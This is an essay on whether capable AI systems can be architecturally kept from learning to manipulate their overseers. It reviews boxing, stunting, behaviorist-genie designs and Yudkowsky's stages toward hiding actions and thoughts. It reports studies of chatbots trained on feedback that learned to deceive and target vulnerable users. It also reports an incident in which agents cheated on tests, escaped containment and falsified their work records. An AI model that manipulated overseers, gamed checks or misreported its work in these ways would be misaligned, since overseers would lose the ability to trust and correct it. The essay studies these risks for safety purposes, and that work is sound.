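# Keeping a Capable AI from Learning to Manipulate Its Overseers: Proposed Architectural Limits and Whether They Can Hold

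## The question and the terms it needs

An overseer is anyone who instructs, checks, approves or can shut down an AI system. Overseers rely on their own judgement, so a system able to steer that judgement can get past any check they perform. Some researchers have therefore proposed building AI systems that never gain the ability to manipulate their overseers. They propose to do this with architectural limits, which constrain what a system is, what it learns from or how its builders connect it to the world, whereas an ordinary rule works only as long as the system follows it.

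Suppose an AI designs the cooling system for a chemical reactor, and an engineer has to approve the design. After a year of working with this engineer, the AI can predict which of two summaries will be approved faster, which appendix the engineer will probably skip, and that a slightly worse design will raise fewer questions. It can use all of this without lying. But if the AI chooses its designs and wording by their chance of approval, the engineer's approval is mostly evidence that the AI predicted the engineer well, and only weak evidence that the reactor will stay cool.

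Can designers withhold an AI's ability to manipulate its overseers, and would the system still be useful enough for anyone to want it? Withholding that ability may also make the system less useful. An AI that knew nothing about engineers could hardly exploit their habits, but it might also write reports that no engineer could follow. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that measures to limit manipulation will probably also curtail good uses of AI in education, emotional support and commerce.

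### Manipulation and its relatives

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, provides the most workable definitions. It defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion has open goals, offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The paper treats coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's choices, and nudging, which changes how those choices are presented, as separate categories.

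In the reactor case, an AI that lays out the failure analysis and answers the engineer's objections persuades with evidence. If it uses what it knows of the engineer's reading habits to arrange the report so that the engineer overlooks a weak valve, it manipulates. If it reports a test that never happened, it deceives, and if it threatens to stop the plant's control software until the engineer signs, it coerces.

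The line between persuasion and manipulation is less clear than these examples suggest. Even a considerate author chooses to open a report with what the reader cares about. Bengio and colleagues call the distinction contentious in practice. They describe manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as influence that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs. That suggests a rough test of whether the engineer would still stand behind the approval after learning exactly why the AI chose its wording. The test won't settle every case, but it distinguishes clear writing from burying the valve.

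A definition of manipulation also has to take a position on harm. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to deliberate, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the manipulation works and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm. By contrast, they point out, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Process harm matters more for AI oversight. If an engineer approves a good design for bad reasons, the approval causes no immediate harm, but the engineer's review no longer works as a check and will let bad designs through too.

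The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to machines, and a designer does not want to settle whether software has intentions before deciding whether to trust it. Bengio and colleagues instead define deception by its observable effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own objectives and actions. They make no assumption about consciousness. The word "systematically" separates deception from honest error. An AI that miscalculates a flow rate also gives the engineer a false belief, but honest errors should sometimes favour approval and sometimes count against it. Errors that keep favouring approval deserve an investigation, regardless of what is happening inside the system.

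### Ability, inclination and opportunity

An AI may go through a thousand design reviews without manipulating anyone because it is unable to, because it is able but not inclined to, or because it is able and inclined but hasn't yet had a good opportunity. We can't tell from the record alone which explanation is true, and each calls for a very different degree of trust.

Bengio and colleagues use the same separation in their analysis of how people could lose control of AI. Losing control would require an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. They then divide the environment into the importance of the processes the system touches, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it is permitted to take. An AI that can send the engineer only a table of temperatures has little opportunity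 to manipulate, however skilled it is. If the same AI had a daily chat window and could schedule its own reviews, it would have more opportunity without being any more skilled.

Akbulut and colleagues draw a related distinction between propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. In their experiments, more frequent cues did not consistently predict greater efficacy, so counting the cues in a transcript will not show how dangerous a system would be if it tried to manipulate people.

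Architectural limits mostly aim to restrict what a system is able to do, and they are attractive because they require so little knowledge of its goals. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), describes the general idea as limiting the system so that "whatever its motivations might be, it cannot pose a threat". A safety case of this form is an inability argument. If it holds, nobody has to prove that the AI is well-meaning, which nobody can dependably do. Anyone making the argument must instead show that the ability is absent and will stay absent when the system learns, gets new tools or is upgraded.

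### What changes when a system can predict its overseers

A human model is any internal representation that a system uses to predict what people believe, want or will do. Even a few numbers that track which proposals a reviewer tends to reject would be a crude one. Theory of mind is the more general skill, which Bengio and colleagues define as the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning. The most delicate part for oversight is inferring what people believe about the system itself, such as whether an engineer trusts it, suspects it, or thinks it incapable of deception.

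The reactor AI could be built in two ways. One version searches through designs, simulates heat flow, and submits whichever design scores best on temperature, cost and reliability. The engineer's approval plays no part in the search. The other version also predicts how likely the engineer is to approve each design under each possible description, and uses that prediction to choose. The two versions may submit the same design on most days. Their behavior differs when a design has a flaw that the engineer could miss, because only the second version can find a description that will lead the engineer to miss it.

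Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the AI's designs are sound, and that the engineer approves 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are sound, and the review is worthwhile. If the AI then presents unsound designs so skilfully that the engineer approves 90% of those too, only half of the approved designs are sound, the same share as if the engineer had approved everything unread. The information in an approval depends on the ratio between the two approval rates, which has fallen from 9:1 to 1:1. The engineer is no more careless than before and might not notice the change, because a review that the AI has steered can feel just like one that went well.

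The same predictions have good uses. To explain a valve failure to someone who has only worked with an older type of valve, an AI has to estimate what that person already believes and what they will misunderstand. Removing human models therefore makes an assistant less helpful. The loss is probably small for simulating heat flow, but tutoring would lose almost all of its value.

A system without an explicit human model could still manipulate its overseers. If its training rewarded approved designs, it could learn to present its work in ways that win approval without representing the engineer as someone with beliefs. A human model lets the system adapt to a new reviewer, or to one who has grown suspicious, without first collecting a long record of successes and failures.

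### Limiting abilities and shaping motives

Most discussion of these limits goes back to a distinction that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* between capability control and motivation selection. Capability control makes a system safe by limiting what it can do, while motivation selection shapes what it wants, for instance by programming in ethical principles or teaching it to keep its activity within narrow bounds. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom argues that developers must have either kind of method in place before a system becomes superintelligent, meaning far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

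*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists several forms of capability control. Boxing confines a system physically or informationally and limits its sensors and its means of acting. Stunting runs it on inferior hardware or data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Bostrom also counted incentive methods as capability control. These arrange the system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, although one could equally say they influence its reasons for acting.

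Bostrom himself saw drawbacks to each form. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists them: a boxed system still has to interact with the world to be useful, a stunted one may be too weak to help or still strong enough to be dangerous, and a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information. The last point applies directly to any plan to withhold knowledge of people. The guide also raises the concern that constraining an AI only delays the problem until somebody less careful builds an unconstrained one. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled system might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its makers' goals, or might at least help to reach a more stable situation.

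Bostrom's heading covers both ability and opportunity. *Option control*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates them. It says that an AI's options depend on both its environment and its capabilities, so a designer can work on either one. Boxing changes the environment but leaves the AI's ability to manipulate intact, while stunting limits the ability itself. If a box fails, a manipulative system escapes with its full ability, which can't happen if the system never acquired it. This is the main reason to try to withhold the ability even though confinement would be simpler to build.

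Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have tended to doubt that such restrictions can work. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, from the same forum, gives the usual reason, which is that a superintelligence's strategies will be too varied and sophisticated for anyone to block. Oversight is also limited, because even a reviewer who could recognise every bad strategy might be too expensive to use on every action. Overseers can check a sample of actions, which works well against repeated misbehaviour but can easily miss a single manipulation at a critical moment. *Option control* disputes the stronger conclusion that restricting a superintelligence's options is hopeless, and argues that the tools deserve study even if it also proves necessary to shape the AI's motives to some extent.

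Alfonseca and colleagues raise the strongest doubt by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can determine whether any given program ever stops. Given any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

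However, the proof concerns arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted classes of program, in train scheduling for example, but doubt that anything so restricted could do the work people want from a superintelligence. Anyone who proposes an architectural limit is making a modest bet that a restricted system can do that work. The proposal requires good grounds for believing that one particular system, built in a particular way, lacks a particular ability, rather than a checker for all programs.

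### Where a designer can intervene

Today's systems get their abilities from training, which adjusts a neural network's weights, the strengths of its connections. In pretraining, a model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on narrower data to improve it in a particular field. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, and in one common version they use human preferences to determine which outputs to reward. A model therefore learns much of what it knows about people during pretraining, and reinforcement learning can then give it a tendency to please them.

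The proposals intervene at six points, some during training and some long after it.

1. What the system learns. Developers can filter material about people out of the training data, try to make a trained model unlearn it, or restrict how a system may represent minds. Arbital, an online collection of articles on AI alignment, describes an extreme version under the name "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands material objects and technology but models human minds only in limited ways, and that might for this reason avoid psychologically manipulating its users.

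2. What it may change in itself. A system that can alter its own code, weights, memory or tools, or build a successor, could acquire an ability that its designers left out. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article on general-purpose AI that carries out limited tasks, includes a design that modifies itself very weakly or not at all, so that people mostly know its algorithms and these mostly stay the same.

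3. Who authorises growth. Under an approval requirement the system gains no new capability until named people have agreed to it. There is an obvious circularity, since the people who approve are also people whom the system might influence.

4. What it can say. An oracle only answers questions, possibly from a restricted set, and a designer can narrow its answers further, down to a number or a yes or no. Proposals to confine an AI in this manner are older than the present generation of language models.

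5. What it gains from influence. If training rewards only near-term results, in what researchers call myopic training, the system earns nothing by shaping what its overseers will think next month. The ability may remain, with less reason to use it.

6. How it is tested. Every one of these limits needs someone to check that the ability is really missing, and a test finds an ability more easily than it establishes an absence. A model that fails to manipulate anyone in a trial may be incapable of it, or may have held back, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

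## How a system could come to manipulate people without being taught to

An AI can learn to manipulate people even if nobody programs it to or collects examples to teach it. Researchers have described four routes. A model can pick up the ability from human writing, which is full of people working out what other people think. Training that depends on human approval can reward manipulation. An agent with an unrelated goal can learn to influence people because influence helps with almost any goal. And a system that reasons well about machines or markets can apply the same reasoning to people. Designers have to consider all four routes because a limit that blocks one may not block the others.

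### Learning from human writing

A language model learns by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. It can predict a negotiation or a detective story better if it tracks what each person knows and suspects, and how they expect the others to react. Developers don't have to ask for this skill, because training rewards anything that improves prediction.

In a 2021 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called text prediction the obvious example of a task that rewards a system for modelling agents who are modelling other agents. He thought predicting the moves of human Go players or evolving artificial agents in social games could do the same. He expected systems trained on such tasks to start concealing things from their operators earlier than other systems would, and suggested leaving these tasks out of training to delay this.

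Training on text gives a model some ability to manipulate people but no reason to do it. A model that can convincingly continue a swindler's letter has learned something about how swindlers work, but it will continue an honest letter just as readily.

### Learning from approval

When the score in reinforcement learning is a person's opinion, a system can raise it by doing better work or by making a better impression, and the training process cannot distinguish between the two.

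Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a chatbot trains on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, and retrained it over several rounds on conversations rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Other language models played the users. In one setting, a user told a therapy-style chatbot about an urge, such as to take drugs. In another, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. In the other settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions that revealed their own views.

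Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged urges it had previously advised against, reported failed bookings as successful, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. The training method sampled varied responses at random and reinforced those that users liked. This was enough to overcome much of the earlier safety training, even though the method involved no planning.

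Most real people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged an addiction, so the team also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users were independent-minded and rated such encouragement badly, while a minority were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rated it well. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxicity as it had before training. At that rate, an auditor who read fifty random conversations would have had about a 36% chance of seeing none with a targeted user.

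The team tried two countermeasures, and neither worked reliably. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The second was to have another model veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

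No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues call the setting about harmful choices unrealistic. The 2% result makes this less serious, because the effect needs only a few real users who would reward bad advice. Training also increased problematic behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But the experiments offer little evidence about slow manipulation over many conversations. When the team tried to optimise over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and did not make the behaviour noticeably worse than one or two turns had.

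The paper also notes that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers during development, so it can exploit weaknesses they share but can't target any one of them. Like a user, an engineer who has reviewed the same reactor AI for a year has habits the system can learn. This makes the results more relevant to oversight than their setting in consumer chatbots suggests.

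### Convincing evaluators without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators to compare language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually trains a separate "reward model" to imitate human ratings, then trains the language model to score well with it. The study used two tasks with known answers, with 250 questions sampled for each. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 people with experience in reading tasks had three minutes to judge it. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The study paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

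For the reading task, the team tried one reward model specialised in reading questions and one trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, people approved more of the output in every case, but its correctness barely improved.

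| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column matters most for an overseer, since it corresponds to the share of unsound reactor designs that the engineer lets through. Carelessness doesn't explain the rise, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the rise wasn't due to a few gullible people either. The trained models argued more consistently for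 wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read. A detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a deliberately sabotaged model did no better than chance on the trained models.

A later review of the code has weakened the paper's main conclusion. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. A model trained under these conditions can still learn to give answers that sound right, even though it cannot learn to give correct ones. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

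The reviewers then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original, it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not reappear. So the original result depended on more than the missing text. The reviewers did not repeat the human study, the version with the specialised reward model or the programming experiment.

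Carroll also co-led the chatbot study, and the reviewers accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in real products. They doubt only that ordinary training on annotators' ratings does so to the extent reported. Evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts. According to the reviewers, the original team defended limited information as a realistic part of human evaluation. The experiment was a poor imitation of normal training in 2024, but it may fairly represent a future in which overseers have to judge work that nobody can fully check.

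### Influence as a means to other ends

In both experiments, training rewarded human approval. An agent might also come to influence people when its goal has nothing to do with approval. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything. Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the subject, listed self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, self-improvement and acquiring resources. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something specifically counteracts them, whether or not they resemble human urges.

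Suppose the reactor AI's goal is to keep the core temperature as low as possible over the next ten years. It can do this better if it stays switched on, gets more computing power and is allowed to operate the valves directly. People decide all of these things, so the AI can achieve more of its goal if it can change their decisions, even if it has no hostility towards the engineer. The same would be true if its goal were to produce cheap electricity or a mathematical proof.

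One objection is that manipulation often backfires. People who deceive others tend to lose their reputations, and laws and customs punish them, so an AI that wants something from people might do better by trading with them. The usual response is that most people also strongly want to fit in, and rarely look for deceptive strategies. An AI without that motive would look for them and use any it expected to get away with. Good detection therefore reduces the incentive, but only as long as the AI cannot defeat the detection.

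A system with an incentive to manipulate people would also need the skill to do so, which general reasoning could supply. To repair an unfamiliar pump, an AI forms a hypothesis about how the pump works, predicts what the pump will do and corrects the hypothesis when the prediction fails. It could apply the same procedure to the engineer it is working with, whose responses it can also observe and predict.

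In the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's exchange with Tallinn, one participant doubted that engineering and social skill come from the same source, suggesting that some autistic people might combine exceptional engineering talent with a below-average ability to manipulate others. Another participant replied that some autistic people do learn to manipulate others, using the same general reasoning they would use to learn car repair, while others find manipulation unpleasant and avoid it. The second participant called this account controversial. If it is right, a good engineer's poor social skills may reflect a lack of interest in acquiring them, and would be weak evidence that a machine could not acquire them.

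### Yudkowsky's five stages

Tallinn asked how a system would go from plotting openly to hiding its plots. He wanted an answer in terms of programs because, in his experience, AI researchers dismissed such accounts for treating machines like people. He had once changed a well-known researcher's mind by presenting the control problem as a plain search through the states of a toy world, including the state of the off button. Yudkowsky responded with five stages, and Tallinn tried to match each to a kind of program.

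1. Repeating what worked. The system does only what training has already rewarded, and plots against its operators only if plotting has itself earned a reward. Tallinn compared it to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions pay without learning how the world works.

2. Planning something new. The system has a model of the world and uses it to find actions it has never tried, which should work for reasons it has never seen play out. Tallinn compared this to tree search, in which a program explores possible sequences of actions and their predicted results. Yudkowsky agreed that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, qualified, although its models did not generalise far.

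3. Planning over longer periods. The plans now extend beyond a single round of interaction. For this, Tallinn thought, the search has to go deeper and the program has to keep enough of its state from one round to the next.

4. Hiding actions. The system has worked out that people exist and how they would react to visible signs of a plot. Its world model must therefore contain people in sufficient detail.

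5. Hiding thoughts. The operators have tools that expose the system's reasoning. The system has worked out that these tools exist, predicts how people will react to what they reveal, and changes its reasoning accordingly.

Yudkowsky saw the sharpest breaks between repeating rewarded behaviour and planning, and between hiding actions and hiding thoughts. He did not argue for this at length, but his descriptions suggest why. A system that only repeats rewarded behaviour cannot take a step whose benefit it has never experienced. More rewards give it more habits, but planning requires a different kind of process. An ordinary planner searches among possible actions. To hide its thoughts, a system must also reflect on itself and treat its own search as something that others can see and that it can control.

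By comparison, he considered the step from long-range planning to hiding actions nearly trivial. The planner already looks for whatever leads to its goal, and it only has to learn that people are watching and may interfere. Designers therefore have a good reason to withhold knowledge of people, since that is the main thing a long-range planner still needs to conceal its actions. For the same reason, even a small leak of that knowledge could undo the protection.

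Tallinn could match the first four stages to programs, but not the fifth. He thought the main search would have to hand its work to a disguised search running inside it, and training would have to be able to discover and reward this arrangement. He could imagine it in the abstract, perhaps by wrongly thinking of the machine as a person, but could not have coded even a toy example. Yudkowsky conceded that this stage was much harder to specify. Another participant later proposed a formal model in which an agent writes programs for an attached computer. The agent's reasoning could then look harmless while the programs did the planning.

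Yudkowsky also described a simpler way a system could end up with hidden thoughts. If developers train it against the bad reasoning they can detect, the bad reasoning they miss survives, and the system does not need to understand that anyone is watching. Something loosely similar happened in the chatbot study. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private space to reason in, it almost always justified its harmful encouragement as good for the user, even though training had never scored such reasoning. An overseer who relied on this reasoning would have found mostly good intentions, but Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answers.

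### Rebuilding a missing skill

Suppose a designer builds an AI with a separate module for manipulating people, then switches the module off or makes it return wrong answers. A comment on the 2021 exchange, which appears to be by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, explains why this might fail. A useful AI also needs a general ability to learn, because its designers can't foresee every skill it will need, such as repairing a teleportation device that nobody has invented yet. An AI with this ability will learn whatever helps with its goal, and manipulating people helps with almost any goal. It would therefore build another manipulation module from scratch, and the commenter saw no way to prevent this.

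If this is right, an agent can become skilled at something because the skill would be useful to it, so whether a system stays unable to manipulate people can depend on whether it has a motive to. An inability argument is meant to hold whatever the system wants, but someone who claims that an AI will remain unable to manipulate its overseers may also have to show that it has no reason to learn. However, the argument linking motive to ability rests on premises that don't hold for every system.

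This argument assumes an agent, a system that pursues some outcome and can direct effort towards learning. A program that takes a reactor design and returns a predicted temperature does neither, and will not build a manipulation module however long it runs. But people may not be content with such programs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents have an economic advantage because they are better at acting. They should also be better at pure inference, since a system that can choose which data to learn from and how long to compute will learn more efficiently. These advantages create competitive pressure to build agents, but a developer could still choose to accept a weaker product.

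The general learner also needs evidence about people. The simulated therapy users came from a pool of 76,800 opening situations, and each rated response gave the training process evidence of what such users like. An AI that receives only physical measurements and a yes or no from a changing panel of strangers has far less to learn from, though it still learns something from each answer. The comment discusses keeping an AI unaware that people exist, but notes that this information is hard to keep out and that the resulting system might not be able to do much of importance.

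Finally, learning a skill takes practice, and clumsy early attempts at manipulation could alert the overseer. If an AI's weights stay fixed after training and it does not remember earlier reviews, it cannot improve from one attempt to the next. An AI that does remember them can improve, and one with a good enough model of people could practice on its own predictions of how they would respond, without making any visible attempts. In the chatbot experiments, the developers provided the practice through repeated retraining, because each round preserved what had worked in the round before.

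This account fits language models imperfectly. Nobody has built them a separate manipulation module that a designer could switch off. They would also start with a good deal of knowledge about people, learned from human writing.

### Whether trained models reason this way

A sceptic can accept that all of this describes an ideal agent but deny that it describes trained models. An ideal agent has definite goals and works out the best way to achieve them. A neural network may instead have a loose collection of habits that training happened to reinforce. A system that never works out what would be useful won't choose manipulation for its usefulness. The chatbot results fit this view, since random variation and reward are enough to explain them.

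The scope of a system's activity also matters. A perfect Pac-Man player pursues its goal relentlessly but threatens nobody, because nothing in the game lets it affect people. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* sets out and then disputes the argument that goal-directed systems with superhuman abilities could lead to catastrophe. Much of the disagreement is over how closely real systems will resemble the ones in that argument.

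Byrnes takes a position in between. According to a summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he holds that instrumental convergence is not inevitable, but becomes likely for sufficiently capable agents that learn by reinforcement and have preferences about outcomes. He counts three arguments for expecting AI to which instrumental convergence fully applies, two from competition and one from training. He considers all three "directionally valid", which is a weaker claim than calling them conclusive.

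The good behaviour of present systems may not settle the question either. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* opens with the interviewer's surprise that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. Byrnes thinks the danger lies in a qualitatively different next generation of AI. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues similarly that the limits of language models need not be the limits of later systems, just as the scripted opponents in video games of the early 2000s revealed little about language models. If so, manipulation observed in today's models is also weak evidence about future ones.

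Recent evidence makes the sceptical view harder to hold, even for current systems. In August 2026, researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated an incident during OpenAI's testing of its own agents. Some of the tasks were, by mistake, impossible to solve legitimately. Over 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds broke out of containment and falsified records of their work that they believed an automated evaluator would inspect. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents often sought better access and new capabilities because these might be generally useful, rather than for any specific part of the cheating.

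This looks much more like instrumental reasoning than a collection of habits. It is less direct evidence about manipulating people, because the agents were trying to get past what they took to be a machine. In Yudkowsky's terms, they were hiding their actions. Not all of them were hiding their thoughts, since the investigators could read many of their motives in their written reasoning. However, an agent that had successfully hidden its thoughts would have left no such trace.

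## Designing a system that does not model people

Several researchers have proposed building a capable AI that never learns enough about people to hide its actions from them. The most explicit proposal is the behaviorist genie. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and a behaviorist genie could model minds only in a few approved ways. Arbital suggests it might still understand matter well enough to invent and deploy nanotechnology. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which studied what people and animals do and avoided discussing what goes on inside them.

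### The behaviorist genie

Suppose the reactor AI has to forecast demand for electricity, which depends on when people come home and cook. A crude human model, such as a table of average demand by hour and outdoor temperature, is enough. A designer could approve only tables of this kind. The AI could then match the reactor's output to demand, but it could not work out what the engineer on duty thought of the last alarm.

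Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* presents the restriction as a way to reduce several dangers. The AI would be less likely to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would also be less likely to commit "mindcrime", the mistreatment of simulated people, which could happen if it modelled someone in such detail that the model itself was conscious. An AI with little understanding of minds would find it harder to redesign its own, and would not be influenced by its guesses about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. Most other problems of controlling a powerful AI would remain.

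One of the two designs the article outlines is an AI that may be able to rewrite itself. It contains a detector that identifies problems turning into problems about minds and sends them to the approved models. To prevent mindcrime, the AI would also need a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI considers and every subprogram it writes, leave no loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to function. All these restrictions would have to survive whatever changes the AI made to itself.

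The detector is the hardest requirement because it has to notice every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people merely affect, which are most of what an engineer deals with. The state of a valve depends on who last serviced it, and the price of steel depends on what buyers expect. If the detector flagged all such cases, the AI could hardly work, but if it ignored them, the AI could learn about people indirectly. The detector also has to interpret the AI's internal workings correctly, since the same kind of numbers could represent the flow of heat or an engineer's patience. Arbital allows for a possible exception in which the AI has a better model of its programmers' intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them. That exception would require someone to know how accurate the model could get before manipulation became possible.

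The other design has fixed, known algorithms and does not improve itself. Its builders choose its abilities one by one and include very little ability to model people. They then only have to stop it from creating human models somewhere else, for example in a program it writes. People would approve each new subject the AI takes up, and would never approve manipulating programmers. This takes constant vigilance. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that tries to open a new area of human modelling every second, with a person checking each one. That comes to 86,400 checks a day, which would occupy 900 people working eight-hour shifts if each check took five minutes.

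### Independent audits

The fullest case for leaving out human models is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine developers who want an AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The developers test it on data from a made-up city, then on stranger ones. Each time, the AI returns a sensible-looking design with metrics and arguments in its favour. The developers must then decide whether to use the AI for the real city.

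Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether a transit design that looks good is actually good depends heavily on whether the AI models people. If the AI models only transit, the design probably is good, because the AI had no other way to make it look good. If it also models what reviewers like, it may have produced a design that suits the reviewers and not the city. How much this matters depends on how much easier it is to produce a bad design that looks good than a good one.

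The result is especially bad when good designs are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI produces 1,000 designs, 100 of them good, and a reviewer passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90 good designs and 90 bad ones pass, so half of the approved designs are good. If the AI tunes its designs to the reviewer so that 60% of the bad ones pass, the reviewer still approves 90 good designs but also approves 540 bad ones. Only about 14% of the approved designs are then good, compared with 10% if designs were picked at random.

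A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the untuned case, an independent reviewer with the same pass rates would approve 81 of the remaining good designs and 9 of the bad ones, raising the share of good designs to 90%. But if the AI has tuned its designs to weaknesses that all reviewers share, the second reviewer will approve mostly the same bad designs as the first, and the share will stay near 14%.

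Kumar and Garrabrant express this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The outputs of an AI with a human model share more information with the reviewer's judgement, so the review is a less independent check on them. They compare such an AI to a student who studies for a test using old tests. The higher the student's score, the less it shows about their knowledge of the subject.

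Leaving out human models does not remove the problem completely. When developers reject a flawed design, they change it and try again, which favours systems whose flaws they fail to notice. If a reviewer passes 10% of bad designs, developers who submit ten bad designs have about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people. Developers test a limited number of versions, whereas an AI could try thousands of designs on its model of the reviewer before submitting one.

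Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that making audits less independent adds some risk, but thought this mattered far less than choosing a good training method. He added that if an AI's work satisfies people, the AI must already have some information about what they want. Another critic noted that transit is an unusually convenient example, because travel time and reliability can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion. This is also true of a reactor's temperature, but much less true of a school curriculum, where an AI with no information about people would have little basis for choosing what to aim for.

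### Bugs, and designs that lie close together

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument assumes that developers will make mistakes, perhaps by badly implementing a correct theory of how to build a safe AI. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want every system close to the intended design to be safe as well. They expect the worst outcomes to be more likely if the AI knows a great deal about people, because those outcomes depend on that knowledge.

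For example, a programming error could reverse an AI's goal. An AI meant to solve abstract puzzles would then be useless, but one whose goal refers to what people value might pursue what they most want to avoid. OpenAI once had a harmless version of this accident while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A bug reversed the reward, which trained the model to get low ratings. The bug also reversed a second term in the calculation, which kept the text fluent when it would normally have turned to gibberish. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon produced only that kind of text. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

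Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system that models people accurately needs only a small change to start manipulating them.

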